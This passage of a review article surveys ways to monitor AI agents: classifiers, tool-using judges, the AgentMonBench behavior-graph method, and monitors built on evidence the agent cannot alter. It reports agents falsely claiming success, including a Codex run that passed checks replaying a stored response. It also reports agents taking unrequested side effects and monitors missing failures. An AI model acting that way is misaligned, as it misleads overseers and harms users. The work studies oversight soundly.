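Advani recommends text classifiers for triage and direct checks of the system for high-stakes uses. At the 10% flag rate, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which is too many for a system that acts without human review. The classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, and a language-model judge takes about four seconds. A direct check requires access to the right system and a definition of the correct result.

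The arithmetic supports dividing the work this way. Suppose 70 of 1,000 claims of success are false, and a direct check costs 40 cents and always gives the right answer. Checking the 100 claims that the classifier flags costs $40 and finds about 50 of the false ones. Checking the other 900 costs $360 and finds the remaining 20 or so, at about $18 each. That is worth paying to find a missing $686 refund, but probably not to find an unrecorded seat preference.

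### Judges that can open the files

Some researchers have given AI judges tools to inspect the results directly. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed each agent's actions to recreate the state at the end of its run. A judge could then open the files, query the database or operate the office software. For tasks that involved finding information, it could visit the web pages the agent had cited. The tests covered 516 runs on 155 tasks.

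Tools raised the F1 scores of two judges, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, by about 13 points on average. F1 combines the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it recognizes, so it can improve without the judge catching more failures. On file tasks, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 30% of successful runs without tools and only 9% with them, but it passed about half of the failed runs either way. On spreadsheet tasks, tools helped GPT-5 mini catch more failures, which matters more. It passed 9% of failed runs instead of 37%, though there were only 38 runs in all.

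In more than nine in ten of its errors on file tasks, DeepSeek had called suitable tools but misread the results or drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one case, an agent had to find all files with duplicate contents and move them to a new folder. The judge compared the files and correctly found that the agent had left one copy of each behind. It also concluded that the instructions probably required moving every copy, but it passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible."

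*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited kind of access. People recorded themselves doing long computer tasks, such as designing a logo in two programs. The researchers paired some recordings with the instructions for a slightly different task. A judge had to notice, for example, that the finished logo contained a pentagon when the instructions asked for a triangle. Judges could use tools to search the screenshots and the log of actions, but could not open the finished files.

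On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could search the recording instead of receiving all of it at once. An open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The software around each model also changed, so searching may not be the only cause. The judges had particular trouble with unwanted side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified them as the problem in 24% of such cases, and no other judge exceeded about 12%. In one recording that Claude Opus 4.7 called a success, the requested project update was complete, but the person had also posted it to a channel for all staff.

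### Web search and running code

A judge can also test an answer against evidence that did not come from the agent. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search for factual claims and a way to run code for programming and mathematics. The judges, mostly versions of GPT-4, picked the better of two answers.

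Tools helped most on hard programming problems. Without them, the judges chose the correct program less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and the judges may have favored code that resembled their own. Running the programs exposed the errors regardless of style. This supports using independent evidence, because a judge built on a model like the agent's can share its mistakes even when it reads the work afresh.

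On long factual answers, search raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%. But a more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools. On a set of hard mathematics problems, that prompt did better than every version with tools. On easy programming problems, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%, possibly because running the code introduced errors.

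The table collects the main comparisons. The studies use different measures of accuracy, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Judge and material | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Detailed prompt, hard programs | 38 | 72 |
| Findeis and colleagues | Simple prompt, long factual answers | 63 | 81 |
| Findeis and colleagues | Detailed prompt, long factual answers | 78 | 80 |
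| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, all tasks | 64 | 77 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, file tasks | 70 | 63 |
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-5.5, hard recordings | 69 | 81 |
| Lù and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 27B, hard recordings | 78 | 70 |

Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of their system's errors on other kinds of material. In 9 it chose the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal to give dangerous help. In 18 the judge was wrong both with and without the tools. Tools seem to help most when they return a clear result that bears directly on the question, such as a program crashing.

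### Connecting what the agent did to the evidence

An agent may also complete a task while making a choice its user would have rejected. No database entry will be missing, so the monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, a paper from October, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test this. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

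- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a software project's documentation. The monitor had to find important behavior in the code that the documentation no longer mentioned.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviors in a project's code without causing any existing test to fail. For instance, a program that should count only exact answers as correct might now accept similar ones.
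- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganizes the material before the monitor reads it. An ordinary program, without a language model, divides the code or conversation into small pieces, labels each with its source, and groups the pieces that belong to one behavior. For code, a group contains a condition, an operation and a result. For a conversation, it contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's report.

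The program also links related groups, such as a function and the code that calls it. In the scoring example, the monitor would see the altered comparison next to the passage requiring an exact match, along with the code that uses the score. The monitor can trace each label to the original line.

Averaged over the eight models tested, the method raised the score for locating the altered code in SilentSwap from 0.41 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for explaining what had changed rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change did not improve. In FeedbackTrace, the share of examples in which a model cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 51% to 56%. Two other language models graded the explanations, and their grades sometimes differed on whether the method had helped.

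Sun and colleagues also traced the failures of three monitors. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor had the right evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures. In FeedbackTrace it had the evidence in all of them, which is less surprising because it received the whole conversation. DeepSeek also had the right evidence when it failed on the duplicate files.

In a separate test of false alarms, half the examples contained nothing worth raising with the user. The method reduced false alarms in eight of nine comparisons, but the monitors still differed greatly. On real conversations, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those that needed attention and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its flags did little to distinguish the two groups. If one conversation in ten needed attention, about 27% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, compared with 11% of Luna's. Each measured flag rate comes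 from only 50 conversations.

The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it do five tasks adapted from real incidents, once with the method and once without. In one task, Codex had to speed up a research program and confirm that the program's connection to an outside service worked. All four connection checks passed, and without the method Codex reported success. With the method, Codex had to inspect the code and records before finishing, and it found that the checks had reused a stored response and that the program had sent no live requests.

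Codex used the record to discover that nobody had tested the connection, and it corrected its report to say that the connection remained unverified. This was an improvement, but Codex did not send a live request to test the connection. Five tasks, each run once, can illustrate how the method might help but can't establish how often it would.

### Evidence the agent cannot change

A monitor with its own access can still fail to be independent. Here, if the monitor had repeated the connection checks through the same software, it could have received the same stored response and passed them again. To check independently, it would have needed to contact the service by another route.

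The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, starts as a new process for every case, with its own workspace and no memory of earlier cases. It opens the agent's finished work and examines the steps that led to it. This separation stops one case from affecting the verdict on another, but the judge still examines files that the agent produced.

Some monitors also have access to too little of the system's state. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes mistakes that barely show on a screen, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. A language model looking at a screenshot may miss this mistake, but a script that reads the spreadsheet's contents can easily detect it.

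The table compares the designs. Costs are those the studies report where they give them, and otherwise describe the work involved.

| Design | What the monitor can reach | Can the agent alter it? | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Advani) | The agent's record | Yes, it writes much of it | About a thousandth of a second |
| Language-model judge (Advani) | The agent's record | Yes, it writes much of it | About 4 seconds |
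| Behavior graph (Sun and colleagues) | Code, or the record of a conversation | Yes, it writes the code and its own messages | One model call for a conversation, up to eight rounds for code |
| Judge searching a recording (Lù and colleagues) | Screenshots and a log of actions | Only through what it does on screen, if separate software makes the recording | $0.09 to $0.66 with commercial models |
| Judge with live access (Shi and colleagues) | Files, databases, office software and websites | Yes, except for most websites | Several tool calls and a working copy of the system |
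| Judge with search or code execution (Findeis and colleagues) | Web pages and the results of running code | Usually not | Several model calls, plus searches or code runs |
| Script (*OpenComputer*) | The exact state of an application | Yes, since changing it is the task | Little to run, but someone must write the check |

An agent needs to change some of the sources a monitor checks to do its job, so the monitor can't avoid every source the agent can change. It can look for one that changes only when the work is done. For example, an airline's agent might be able to mark a support ticket "refunded" without paying anyone. The card company's record of the refund is better evidence, because the agent can't create it just by typing a message. The monitor should fetch that record itself, with read-only access, instead of accepting a copy from the agent.

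Even the card company's record can verify only what the monitor checks it for. It would confirm the $686 refund but wouldn't show that the agent had also canceled the customer's return flight. The judges of screen recordings found this kind of error very hard to identify. To catch it, a monitor could compare the customer's account before and after the agent's work and flag every change that nobody requested.
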